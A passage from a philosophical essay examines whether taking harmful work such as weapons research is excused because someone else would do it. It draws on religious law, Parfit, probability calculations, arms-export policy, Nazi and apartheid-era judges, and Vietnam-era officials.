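| Canteen cook at the factory | Unclear | Complicit to a very small degree, if at all |

Replaceability therefore matters most for people with peripheral roles in a project. It gives the supplier and the cook some excuse on Lepora and Goodin's account, but does little to excuse the engineer on either account. George would be doing the laboratory's research himself, so his position is much like the engineer's.

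### Older rules about helping wrongdoers

Religious lawyers have long discussed whether people are guilty of helping with a sin that would have been possible without them. In the *Babylonian Talmud* (Avodah Zarah 6a–b), the rabbis ask why Jews may not trade with idolaters just before the idolaters' festivals. One possible reason is the verse in Leviticus against putting a stumbling block before the blind, which the rabbis apply to helping people sin. Rabbi Nathan's example is holding out a cup of wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink. Someone objects that the helper in this example is guilty even though the nazirite could have picked up the wine himself. The reply is that Nathan must have meant two people on opposite sides of a river, where the nazirite can't reach the wine without help. If he could reach it, handing it to him would not break the biblical rule.

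This supports the replacement defence less than it seems to, because the nazirite on the near bank doesn't need a helper, whereas an arms company does need an engineer. Later authorities disagreed about a closer case, in which the wrongdoer depends on help and several people are willing to give it. Jewish law forbids loans at interest between Jews, and it treats the lender and the borrower as helping each other to sin. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Nature of Lifnei Iver*, if the lender could easily have found another borrower, the Mishneh LaMelech, a commentary on Maimonides' legal code, still finds the borrower guilty of placing a stumbling block, while the rulings known as Pnei Moshe acquit him. Rabbi Manning (2017), in *Misguiding Others*, describes the same division over any case in which the only other possible helper is also a Jew and would therefore be breaking the same law.

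Abraham's correspondent quotes the reasoning of the Mishneh LaMelech. If the nazirite can take the cup himself, he will drink without help. If he is across the river and two people are willing to pass it to him, somebody will break the rule whichever of them passes it, and that person is guilty. This resembles Thompson's objection that an excuse available to every helper would leave nobody responsible.

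Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that the two sides may disagree about why helping is wrong. If it is wrong because it creates a hazard, a borrower who steps in where others are waiting creates no new one, but if it is wrong because it contributes to the sin, he contributes as directly as anyone could. People who count only the difference an act makes disagree with people who object to complicity on the same point.

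Even if one accepts the exception, it applies only when the wrongdoer could get the forbidden thing elsewhere. Manning reports that Rashi, the medieval commentator, thought a theoretical possibility was enough, while the Meiri required a practical one. The Meiri's standard is much harder for a job applicant to meet, because she has to know that the employer could really fill the post without her.

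Yeshivat Har Etzion's *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind (2)* explains that, according to one group of medieval commentaries, the rabbis added their own prohibition on helping a sinner even if he could manage alone. The Ketav Sofer limited this prohibition to help given while the sin is taking place. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein limited it to things that have no permitted use, so the owner of a wedding hall may rent it to people who will probably break religious law there. By Feinstein's standard, a chemist who makes nerve gas has less of an excuse than a firm that sells glassware to the laboratory.

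Manning's notes also contain an early argument similar to the less-harm version. Under Jewish law, a man may not cut off the hair at the sides of his head, and a woman may not do it for him. The nineteenth-century authority Akiva Eiger pointed out that a man who cuts this hair himself breaks two prohibitions, one by cutting and one by being cut, but if a woman cuts it, he breaks only the second. Eiger asked how she could be making him stumble if she saves him from the worse sin. Manning presents this as a challenge to the rule, not as a settled exception.

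These rulings don't transfer directly to weapons work, because a stumbling block mainly endangers the sinner. A nazirite who drinks breaks his own vow, whereas a missile kills other people, who have their own complaint against anyone who helped build it. But scholars apply the rules to paid work. Manning's list of practical questions includes printing, catering, and the sale of weapons to potential murderers. *A Jewish Look at Lawyering Ethics* (Resnicoff, 1998) uses the rules on enabling and facilitating wrongdoing to ask which clients' aims a lawyer may assist.

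Catholic moral theologians also give replaceability a limited role. They distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, however many other people would have done the same. Material cooperation can be permissible if the helper has a serious enough reason, and he needs a stronger one when his help is closely connected to the wrong or when the wrongdoer could not act without it. An electrician who maintains a weapons laboratory's wiring could point to his family's needs, which are more likely to be a serious enough reason if the laboratory could easily replace him. The work of a chemist who makes the laboratory's poison gas more lethal is harder to defend, because it is hard to do that work without sharing his employer's intention.

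### How people judge replaceable contributors

Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding experiments also show how much less responsibility people assign to someone who is replaceable. The craftspeople always contributed equally, but some were easier to replace than others. Each experiment had 100 participants. Half rated the craftspeople's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100, and the other half rated gears in a machine that worked.

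Wu and Gerstenberg predicted the ratings from the chance that at least one substitute would have been available. If the possible substitutes are available with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

With three other carpenters who are each 75% likely to be free, the chance is 98%. If each is only 25% likely to be free, it is 58%. The results for the craftspeople were:

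| Experiment | What varied | Estimated fall in rating when a replacement goes from impossible to certain | Participants who best fitted a model that ignores replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of replacements | 28 points | 18 of 50 |
| 2 | Number of replacements and how busy they were | 13 points | 17 of 50 |
| 3 | The same, and how busy the contributor had been | 16 points | 10 of 50 |

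In the second experiment, participants gave an average rating of 63 to someone with four readily available replacements and 70 to someone with four busy ones. The first replacement made more difference than each later one. Participants therefore did not simply count the potential replacements, but the effects were small compared with the whole scale. In the first experiment, the estimates imply that even certain replacement would lower a rating only from about 88 to 60. If these judgements are any guide, they support only partly excusing people who are replaceable.

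They are a poor guide to moral blame, though, because ratings for gears fell in the same way, by an estimated 42, 19 and 24 points, and people don't consider gears morally responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) later corrected their description of the method in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*. They had reported assigning participants at random to rate people or gears, but in each experiment the first 50 had rated people and the next 50 had rated gears. This makes comparisons between the two groups less reliable. It affects the main result much less, since every participant rated both contributors who were easy to replace and contributors who were harder to replace.

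Wu and Gerstenberg expect the pattern to hold for blame too. They cite earlier research in which people held someone who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out, possibly because the person carrying it out seemed easier to replace. Most employees carry out other people's decisions, so they might well get some sympathy. But that would not show that people are right to hold replaceable workers less responsible, and a sizeable minority in these experiments didn't do so. One of them explained that the ship needed all three trades, however many other people were available.

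### Blame and permission

A consequentialist can accept most of these claims about blame and still recommend taking the job. She judges the decision by its outcome, but whether someone deserves blame may depend on what the action reveals about his character or on whether blaming him does any good. The gunman who fires first is a dangerous man with a murderous motive, and there is good reason to condemn him and lock him up. So a consequentialist can blame the gunman for the killing and still hold that what he should have done depends only on the difference his action would make.

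This reply is hard to believe in the gunman's case. It implies that the shooting itself was almost blameless, since the victim lost only a second of life, and that the real fault lay in the gunman's character. Most people would say that he wronged the man he shot, and a theory of complicity or causation explains why.

The reply is more convincing for the less-harm version. Suppose two engineers could each take a post at the arms manufacturer and do 100 units of harm where the replacement would have done 120. One wants to spare the victims the extra 20 units, and the other wants the company car. Their choices have the same effects, so a consequentialist would reach the same verdict on whether each should accept. But we would judge the two people very differently, which suggests that how much blame someone deserves doesn't depend only on whether the act was permissible.

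It also seems wrong to blame the well-meaning engineer for all 100 units as if they would not exist without her. Kutz would still hold her accountable for what the company does, but that need not mean blaming her. She might owe the victims an explanation, or help rebuilding their homes, that a stranger would not owe them.

Lepora and Goodin leave room for a similar answer. They think contributing to wrongdoing can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. This condition is demanding, because the engineer would have to show that she couldn't prevent the 20 units of harm in some other way, such as by giving evidence to a regulator or working for an arms control group. She would also need to be fairly sure of being replaced, because if the chance is only 80%, she can expect to add harm by taking the job.

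None of these writers gives a figure for how much complicity should count against a reduction in harm. If it counts for nothing, only the difference the engineer makes matters. If it always outweighs the reduction, she must let 20 people die to avoid taking part, which is the purist's position. The reasonable answers lie between these extremes, and complicity should probably count for more when the work is closer to the wrong, as designing a warhead is closer than keeping the company's accounts. The no-difference version, in which the engineer's replacement would do exactly the same harm, is easier to assess because her complicity is a reason against the job and there is no reduction in harm to weigh against it.

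## What follows if every applicant reasons this way

Suppose ten engineers are qualified for the missile job and all ten would accept it. Each can truthfully say that the arms manufacturer would build the missile without her, but it couldn't if all ten refused. On one view, we should therefore judge what the ten do as a group, because each can be right about her own choice even though together they make a weapon they could have refused to make.

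People often object by asking, "What if everyone did that?" The engineer can reply that she would be happy for everyone to follow her rule of taking harmful work only when refusing would achieve nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) saw that this kind of reply was possible and looked for an objection based on what people do together.

### Parfit's two killers

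In Parfit's first case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither X nor Y harms the man, since he would have died if only one of them had held back, but thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together kill the man, who would have lived if both had held back.

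In the second case, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit again thinks both act wrongly, as members of a pair who together harm him. In the third case, X gives the man the same poison, but Y can save someone else's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it.

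Parfit counts as members of the guilty group only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include anybody, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. This test makes Y part of the guilty pair in the second case but not in the third, where the smallest group is X alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

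### Whether a replacement belongs to the set

In all three cases, both people do something to the victim. The runner-up for the missile job, however, has only applied for it, and may spend the next ten years building bridges if the engineer accepts.

If being ready to take the job counts as an act, the smallest group is all ten candidates, since any one of them would have been enough. That group includes the engineer, but also nine people who never worked on a missile. They may deserve some criticism for being willing, but it is hard to believe that they harmed anyone. If only doing the work counts, the engineer is the only possible member, and her refusal alone would have saved nobody, so Parfit's principle gives no reason to condemn her. Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relies mainly on intuitions about sets of acts that overdetermine a harm. A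 replacement who never starts work hasn't performed such an act.

The principle suits large projects better. If a laboratory employs fifty chemists and could manage with forty, no single chemist makes a difference, but all fifty together produce the weapon.

The third case does suggest that an applicant could usefully ask whether she would still want the job if all the other candidates withdrew. An engineer who would take it anyway, for the salary, is like Y in the second case. If she wants it only to keep out someone worse, and would refuse if nobody else was willing, she is more like Y in the third. But all ten candidates might be reluctant in this way, each prepared to accept only because the others would. Then if the first one refused and the rest knew how reluctant they all were, nobody would take the job, and all ten would have been mistaken in believing that someone else would.

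Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* that Parfit assumes we can easily assign responsibility for a single act from the total effects of a set of acts. The missile job supports this objection, because how we assign responsibility there depends on whether we count an application as an act.

### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit soon abandoned the argument. In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) says that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. He separates what would be right if we knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. When X and Y shoot together, they jointly act wrongly in the first sense, although neither does so individually. Blame depends on the second sense, and therefore on what each man had reason to expect.

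If the two shots are a coincidence, each man expects to shorten the victim's life, so each acts wrongly. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire. But if they made no agreement and each is justifiably certain that the other will shoot, Parfit can criticise only their motives.

This concedes the no-difference version when replacement is certain, at least for people who judge acts by their consequences. It also shows how little uncertainty it takes to undermine that version. Parfit argues that if there is the slightest chance that enough other people will also choose the better option, a consequentialist ought to choose it, provided that trying alone can't make things worse. If trying alone can make things worse, she has to consider how likely the others are to join her. The two versions of the replacement defence differ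 in this respect:

| | Harm if the engineer takes the job | Harm if only she refuses | Harm if all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-difference version | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Less-harm version | 100 | 120 | 0 |

In the top row, refusing can't increase the harm and might prevent it, though the engineer may lose a salary. In the bottom row, refusing alone makes things worse. Parfit compares this position to standing on the lower of two peaks, where a person moving alone can only go downhill, but people moving together could reach higher ground.

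An engineer on the lower peak may still be able to do more than accept the job. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that choosing the best option given what others do is not always enough, and that someone who could have persuaded the whole group to do something better ought to have done so. For a job applicant, this might mean speaking to the other candidates before she answers the employer.

### The chance that one refusal decides the matter

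The engineer is pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides the outcome, only if the other nine candidates would all refuse. If each refuses independently with probability *q*, the chance that all nine refuse is *q*⁹. This is about 0.2% when *q* is 0.5 and about 39% when *q* is 0.9.

| Chance that each of the other nine refuses | Chance that all nine refuse | Effect of her refusal if a replacement would do 100 units of harm | Effect if a replacement would do 120 units |
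|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | Prevents 0.2 units | Adds 20 units |
| 80% | 13% | Prevents 13 units | Adds 4 units |
| 90% | 39% | Prevents 39 units | Prevents 26 units |
| 95% | 63% | Prevents 63 units | Prevents 56 units |

These amounts are expected values. With the more harmful replacement, refusing starts to reduce expected harm when each of the other candidates is about 82% likely to refuse. The elasticity estimate is an average for a whole labour market, whereas this calculation is for one post and a known list of candidates.

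The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that consequentialists can condemn acts that will probably make no difference. His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect is the suffering of one chicken. Kagan assumes that this outweighs the pleasure of eating one, so the shopper should not buy it. The size of the crate doesn't affect the result, because a larger crate makes an order less likely but larger.

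This cancellation depends on the shopper having no idea how many chickens other people will buy that day, so that she treats every possible total as equally likely. If the engineer were just as ignorant, and thought it equally likely that any number of her nine rivals, from none to all, would refuse, her chance of being pivotal would be 1 in 10. Refusing would then prevent 10 units of expected harm, a tenth of the total. But applicants usually know something about their profession, and the table shows that this can make the true figure much lower or higher. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Kagan's general answer. In contested jobs, at least, his answer can't guarantee that the expected harm will be large enough to matter.

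Kagan accepts that his argument no longer applies if the shopper knows she isn't pivotal. He imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who have reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Her purchase would be the 67th and trigger nothing, so a consequentialist has no objection to it, leaving aside its influence on other people. An employer who tells an applicant that nine other people have already agreed to take the job is much like the caller. But Kagan stipulates that the caller is reliable, while an employer who wants to fill the job has a reason to exaggerate.

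A small chance can still matter when the stakes are high. Parfit points out that nuclear engineers would clearly be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe. If a chemical weapon would kill 10,000 people, a 1 in 512 chance of stopping the weapon saves about 20 lives in expectation. That is a strong reason for George to refuse if his replacement would be no worse than he is. If the replacement would finish the weapon sooner, George has to weigh those 20 lives against the extra deaths his refusal would probably cause.

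It would be a mistake to hold each candidate responsible for a tenth of the missile's harm, as Parfit's rescue example shows. Four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If she counted shares, she would join them, because her share of the rescue would be twenty lives. But the four would have saved all the miners without her, and the ten other people would die.

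### Norms, boycotts and public refusals

The calculation treats the nine decisions as independent, but engineers read the same news and belong to the same professional bodies. Suppose their institute is about to vote on whether to condemn missile work, and the vote is equally likely to go either way. If it condemns the work, each candidate is 90% likely to refuse, and if it doesn't, each is 10% likely to. Before the vote, each candidate is therefore 50% likely to refuse, as in the top row of the table. But the chance that all nine refuse is about 19%, roughly a hundred times higher than if they decided independently, because the vote influences them all in the same direction. An engineer who assumes that her colleagues decide independently may badly underestimate what her refusal could achieve.

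A norm can also reduce the number of candidates. If five of the nine would never consider the job, and the other four are each 50% likely to refuse, the chance that she is pivotal rises from 0.2% to about 6%.

Public refusals matter most when the norm against taking the job is already strong. Suppose the engineer explains in a trade journal why she turned the job down, and this raises each colleague's chance of refusing from 80% to 90%. The chance that the post stays empty rises from 13% to 39%. If she instead raises their chance of refusing from 50% to 60%, the post is still 99% likely to be filled. The first few people to refuse may therefore do almost nothing to keep the post empty, and have to justify refusing by its effect on later refusals, or on other grounds such as integrity.

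Boycotts are particularly difficult when there is only one post, because a single person can break them. They work better against projects that need many specialists. If a laboratory needs fifty chemists and only sixty would otherwise join, eleven refusals leave it short.

What Parfit calls a joint conditional agreement could make every candidate pivotal. Each person promises to do her part only if everyone else makes the same promise. If the ten engineers agree to refuse on these terms, each signature makes a difference, because the agreement lapses without it. But they have to trust one another, and Parfit notes that large groups will rarely reach unanimity. Ten candidates might reach it if they knew who the others were, but the employer could still advertise again.

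### Deciding one after another

80,000 Hours answered the collective objection in 2012, when it was still encouraging some people to take high-paid jobs to donate. The applicants in its *Collective Action* are altruistic graduates who all consider an industry harmful. Each thinks her donations would do more good than her presence would do harm, so they all join, although they agree it would be better if none of them worked there.

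80,000 Hours replies that this is convincing only if the graduates all decide at once, whereas they decide over several years and can see what the others have done. As more altruists join the industry, the average worker there donates more, so each new donor adds less. The early entrants also take the easy opportunities to make the industry less harmful. Eventually joining is no longer the best option, and the number of altruists in the industry settles at about the right level. An organisation like 80,000 Hours can speed this up by keeping count of how many have joined.

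Deciding in sequence does give applicants better information. If the engineer learns that six candidates have already turned the missile job down, only three remain after her. Even if each is 50% likely to refuse, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all three will, in which case her own refusal would leave the job unfilled. The last candidate on the list knows that the job will go unfilled if she refuses.

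But the reply covers only a small part of the objection. The graduates share goals and tell each other what they are doing. Other people who might work in the industry may do neither, and many weapons laboratories keep their staff lists secret. Finding the right number of altruists for a harmful industry also doesn't show that the industry should have any workers. And the mechanism depends largely on donations, so it mostly doesn't apply to applicants who plan to keep their salaries.

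Applicants who adjust to one another can also all end up on Parfit's lower peak. Imagine that six scrupulous engineers run a project that would collapse if three of them left at once. If only one leaves, the company hires a careless replacement and the work becomes more dangerous. Each engineer, seeing the others stay, correctly decides to stay too. This would happen whatever order they decided in, even if they knew one another's plans perfectly, so to stop the project they would need to agree to resign together.

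Careers are also slow to reverse. A graduate who joins an industry because it has few altruists may find ten years later that it has too many. By then she may have a mortgage and skills worth little elsewhere.

### Arms exports

Governments use the replacement defence too, and they have more power than job applicants to change what their rivals do. Butterflies and Wheels, citing the *Mirror*, dates Tony Blair's remark about other countries supplying the arms to 25 July 2002. He may have made it at his 90-minute news conference that day, which VOA's *Blair* (2002) reported mainly for his comments on Iraq.

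Arms exports were already controversial that month. The government had just changed its guidelines to allow the sale of parts for American fighter planes destined for Israel. According to BBC News' *Straw defends arms sales change* (2002), Foreign Secretary Jack Straw did not believe that Britain would make the world safer by leaving the arms business.

That November, two British think tanks published a reply to the claim that others would sell arms if Britain didn't. In *The Missing Link in Labour's Foreign Policy*, Mepham and Eavis (2002) point out that the government doesn't accept this argument for drugs or child pornography. They add that Britain has signed human rights agreements that forbid some sales, and that other countries' refusal to accept such duties doesn't release it from them. They also argue that a government worried about less scrupulous competitors should work for high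 common standards instead of lowering its own.

The first point shows that the government does not consistently judge actions only by the difference they make. It had banned landmines and instruments of torture, which other countries could presumably have supplied. A minister could reply that ordinary weapons are different because they have legitimate uses, but that is a separate defence, which doesn't depend on what rivals would do. The legal point is sound but limited, since a promise to obey a rule usually isn't conditional on everyone else obeying it. It resembles the Jewish authorities' view that a helper is still guilty when the only other possible helpers are forbidden to help.

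The third point concerns the filling premise. Blair's government had helped to secure a European Union code of conduct on arms exports, partly to stop strict countries from losing sales to lax ones. In 1998 Robin Cook, then foreign secretary, said that European countries would no longer compete for contracts at the expense of human rights. The code also included a system for telling other members, the potential replacements, when a country had refused a licence. Mepham and Eavis still thought the code too weak, and wanted the EU to make it legally binding.

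States may find this coordination easier than job applicants do, because there are fewer of them. Dawn's *Money or morality* reports an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Britain had 17.4% of the world arms market and the United States almost half. If a buyer wants a weapon that only Britain and two other countries make, and each of the other two is 90% likely to refuse, there is an 81% chance that Britain's decision determines whether the buyer gets it. With nine other suppliers, the chance would be 39%. For rifles, which many countries make, it would be much lower.

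Refusing alone may also cost a government less than ministers suggest. Mepham and Eavis wanted restrictions that would affect at most a fifth of British arms exports. They cite a study by two Ministry of Defence economists and two academics, which estimated that even halving arms exports would eliminate about 49,000 defence jobs but create about 67,000 others over five years, generally at lower wages. If the economic loss is that modest, even a fairly small chance of preventing a harmful sale could justify a refusal.

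Arms companies also have an interest in common rules, because a rule that binds their competitors too is less likely to lose them contracts. Amnesty International UK describes a press conference at which Margaret Beckett, who later became foreign secretary, joined campaigners and the Defence Manufacturers Association in calling for tough arms controls. The United Nations adopted an Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but Russia, one of the largest exporters, did not join. Until all the main suppliers of a weapon accept a rule, a minister can still truthfully say that a particular buyer will go elsewhere, though a minister who says this while opposing common rules helps to keep it true.

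Britain faced another dispute over aircraft parts in September 2024, when it suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel but largely exempted components for the F-35 fighter. The government argued that it could not keep the parts from Israel without disrupting the supply of F-35s to every country that flew them. This was almost the reverse of Blair's argument, since ministers were claiming that Britain would be hard to replace and that refusing would make too much difference.

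## Whether a scrupulous person in the post does less harm

Someone who takes a contested job to keep out a worse candidate has to do less damage in it than that candidate would have, and keep this up for years under superiors who want the harmful work done. Officials in Nazi Germany said they had stayed in their posts for this reason, and so did some judges in South Africa under apartheid. The judges had the better case, largely because of what their posts allowed them to decide.

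### Franz Schlegelberger and the worse man

Franz Schlegelberger became the senior civil servant in the German Ministry of Justice in 1931. He ran the ministry from January 1941, when the minister died, until Hitler appointed Otto Thierack as minister in August 1942. In 1947 an American court at Nuremberg tried him alongside other Nazi judges and officials in the Justice Case.

He argued that he had stayed to protect the courts from Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and the police and wanted to take over the courts' work. He feared that if he resigned, a worse man would replace him. In a statement to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, his defence cited the BBC's comment on his retirement that the last judge in Germany had disappeared. Most of the other defendants made some version of the same argument for staying.

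Military Tribunal III accepted much of this defence in its *Opinion and Judgment*, agreeing that Himmler was attacking the courts and that there was "much truth" in the fear of a worse successor. Under Thierack, the police took over the functions of the courts and murdered "untold thousands" of Jews and political prisoners. Two months after his appointment, the ministry ordered the transfer to the SS of Jewish prisoners and of Poles serving more than three years. A prison chaplain testified that the first group of prisoners sent from Amberg to the Mauthausen concentration camp had reportedly all died.

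So Schlegelberger was right about his replacement, but the tribunal still convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, mainly because of how he had used the post. In April 1941 he sent Hitler's chancellery a draft that became the basis of a law against Poles and Jews, under which the courts convicted 61,836 people in 1942. He signed the decree that made the courts try the victims of "Night and Fog", a programme for secretly removing suspected resisters from occupied countries. He ordered the killing of a Jewish man named Luftgas because Hitler asked for it. He also pardoned a policeman convicted of brutality towards a suspect.

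The tribunal concluded that the ministry had held off Himmler by doing the leadership's "dirty work" itself. A letter of January 1941 shows the pressure it was under. A senior prosecutor told the ministry, for Schlegelberger's attention, that courts were sometimes sentencing Polish civilians to two or three years in prison for offences that the police might punish with death. The easiest way to keep such cases in court was to make the courts harsher. When a more ruthless rival can take over harmful work, anyone trying to moderate it may be able to keep his influence only by giving his superiors much of what the rival would give them.

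The judges also called it "cold comfort" to the survivors that the courts had killed fewer people than the police, and thought that crimes committed in judicial robes harmed the state in a way that open atrocities did not. Someone could accept both points and still believe that Schlegelberger's resignation would have made things worse. But the tribunal also said that he "resigned too late", and asked why, if the judiciary could kill thousands, the police couldn't kill tens of thousands.

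This last argument uses the less-harm version's own standard, the amount of harm done, but attributes part of the successor's harm to the predecessor. Suppose an official does 100 units of harm a year and his successor would do 120. By staying another year, the official prevents 20 units. But if the laws he drafts in that year enable the successor to do 130 units a year instead, the extra year does more harm than good once the successor has served more than two years.

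The tribunal didn't show how large this effect was. The SS had other sources of power, and the judges described the ministry's part in the exterminations as small compared with that of the SS and the Gestapo. We also can't infer from what Thierack did in 1942 what a worse minister would have done in January 1941. Schlegelberger may have delayed some of the transfers to the SS, but doing so meant writing the laws himself.

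His case is also an imperfect test of what a scrupulous official can achieve, because he shared some of the government's aims. In March 1933 he objected in cabinet to imposing the death penalty retroactively on the people accused of burning down the Reichstag, but within a few years he was praising Hitler in speeches to judges. After the pogrom of November 1938 he urged that the children of German Jews should no longer receive citizenship. The tribunal believed that he came to loathe the evil he did, but noted that he had accepted 100,000 Reichsmarks from Hitler when he retired. It sentenced him to life imprisonment, but according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website on teaching history, the American High Commissioner released him on health grounds in 1950.

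### Whether judges should have resigned under apartheid

South Africa's Parliament could pass almost any law, and judges could not strike down the statutes that enforced apartheid. In 1984 two law professors, Raymond Wacks and John Dugard, debated in the *South African Law Journal* whether a judge who thought these laws unjust should resign.

Wacks held that an honest judge should resign. Judges often respond to a bad statute by looking for better principles elsewhere in the law, but Wacks thought that racial inequality ran through all of South African law. A judge who read liberal values into it would therefore be misdescribing the law he had sworn to apply. If he would neither enforce injustice nor lie about the law, he had to leave. By staying, he also lent his reputation to the government, which wanted people to see independent judges at work. A fact-finding team from the International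 Commission of Jurists similarly said that the judges gave the legal system "undeserved credibility". *Complicity or Complacency?*, in The Montreal Review, points out that no judge then on the bench could claim that the system had been free of its essential injustice when he joined it.

Dugard disputed Wacks's account of the law, arguing that Parliament had left much of the older common law in place and that this law favoured equal treatment and personal liberty. Judges could use it honestly, by choosing the less oppressive reading of an unclear statute or by refusing to assume that Parliament had overridden a basic right. A judge who resigned would give up these opportunities and achieve very little. *To Resign or Not to Resign* (Ellmann, 1997) reports that Dugard considered isolated resignations meaningless and the prospect of more than a handful "fanciful". No judge was likely to be pivotal,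 in the sense used for the ten engineers, in a mass walkout, but a single judge could decide the case in front of him.

The American law professor Stephen Ellmann sides with Dugard, and his main example is a 1982 ruling by Richard Goldstone. A magistrate had convicted a Ms Govender, a South African of Indian descent, of living in an area reserved for whites, and had ordered her eviction, as courts then did automatically. Goldstone noticed that an earlier statute said the court "shall" order eviction, but that since 1966 the law had said only that it "may". He ruled that magistrates had to make full enquiries before evicting anyone, and suggested they consider personal hardship and whether the person had anywhere else to live. Lawyers came to treat the ruling as forbidding eviction unless other housing was available, which it rarely was. In Johannesburg, where people apparently broke this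 law most often, prosecutions under it stopped.

The example is unusually good evidence for the less-harm version because it gives some idea of what a replacement would have done. Judges and lawyers had overlooked the change of wording for sixteen years, so the next judge might well have overlooked it too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the second judge on the panel agreed with Goldstone and somebody else might have raised the point later. But many people benefited, and as far as Ellmann can tell, nobody was worse off. He contrasts this with a judge in Nazi Germany who saves one defendant by finding that he is not really Jewish, but whose reasoning may then help to condemn others.

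Goldstone's ruling doesn't show that judges could usually do as much. During the state of emergency in the late 1980s, the chief justice of the country's highest court gave the most important security cases to panels on which the same small group of judges always had a majority. Ellmann calls them the "emergency team" and thinks some of their decisions were very bad. A liberal judge on the court held the same post as they did but had almost no say in those cases. The decisions improved noticeably when a new chief justice ended the practice.

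Wacks's worry about legitimacy is harder to assess. Ellmann cites survey evidence that black South Africans saw the legal system as having some legitimacy, which suggests that fair-minded judges improved its reputation. He doubts that this made apartheid itself more acceptable, because no court decision slowed the opposition to it. He also thinks that respect for the courts may have helped the country establish a constitutional democracy later. He admits that he has the benefit of hindsight, and a judge in 1984 could not have relied on such a good outcome.

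Dugard seems right about judges like Goldstone, but his argument defends only those who use the discretion they have. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, whose work McCormick (2019) discusses, holds that judges could have exposed the injustice of apartheid by insisting on ordinary principles of the rule of law. Many did not, and they also declined to appear before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission when it later examined the legal profession's part in apartheid. Dugard's argument does not answer Wacks's objection in the case of a judge who stayed in order to moderate the law and then applied it as harshly as everyone else.

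### How much the holder of a post can matter

No judge resigned from the apartheid bench for openly political reasons, so we can't compare the courts with and without their liberal members. The effect of individual judges is easier to measure in American immigration courts, where they decide whether people who fear persecution may stay in the country. These courts assign many cases more or less at random, so large differences between judges in the same building are unlikely to come only from the cases.

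In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. Judges who had previously worked in immigration enforcement tended to grant it less often. In a 2016 report, the US Government Accountability Office tried to allow for differences between cases. It estimated that the chance of asylum for a typical applicant whom the government was already trying to deport could vary by 57 percentage points depending on the judge.

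These figures show that who holds the post can matter a great deal, but they exaggerate the difference a particular candidate can expect to make. The person who would otherwise get the post is unlikely to be the harshest judge in the court. Suppose a new judge would decide 400 cases a year and grant 50% of them. If the other candidate would have granted 40%, she grants 40 more cases a year. With the same caseload, the gap between the two extreme judges in Miami would be 332 cases a year. A judge with a higher grant rate also doesn't necessarily do less harm, since some applicants have no valid claim, and a judge with a low rate may be applying the law conscientiously.

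More recent figures show how far superiors can shift the whole range. According to the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group that publishes court data, the share of asylum seekers who won asylum or other relief fell from about 38% in August 2024 to about 19% a year later. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which can set precedents that bind them and can dismiss them. It dismissed dozens in 2025. A lenient judge might still have granted asylum more often than her colleagues, but she could no longer count on keeping the post.

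Few contested jobs come with as much discretion as a judge's. George would probably have a supervisor, a research plan and colleagues who could see if he was working slowly. And in Schneider and colleagues' experiment, every worker had some discretion, but even the more scrupulous usually didn't use it to reduce the harm.

### Why people moderate less than they expected

James Thomson, who worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House in the 1960s, tried to explain why colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War had neither resisted it more strongly nor resigned. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?", published in *The Atlantic* in 1968, he described what he called the effectiveness trap. An official who objects too often loses his reputation for being effective, and with it his influence, so he lets the present issue go in order to be heard on a more important one. He has even more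 reason not to resign, because he would lose all his influence at once.

Each decision to hold back can be sensible. But if a more important issue always lies ahead, the official saves his influence for years and never uses it. He may even believe that he is moderating the policy, because he has in mind all the arguments he plans to make.

Thomson also thought that the administration had domesticated its dissenters. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the house devil's advocate, asking for his objections from time to time. Ball could then feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues that they had heard both sides, while the escalation continued. Thomson admitted that he had felt proud himself when his superior in the White House called him his "favorite dove". Thomson also allowed that things might have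 got worse faster without Ball, which is a modest form of the less-harm version of the defence.

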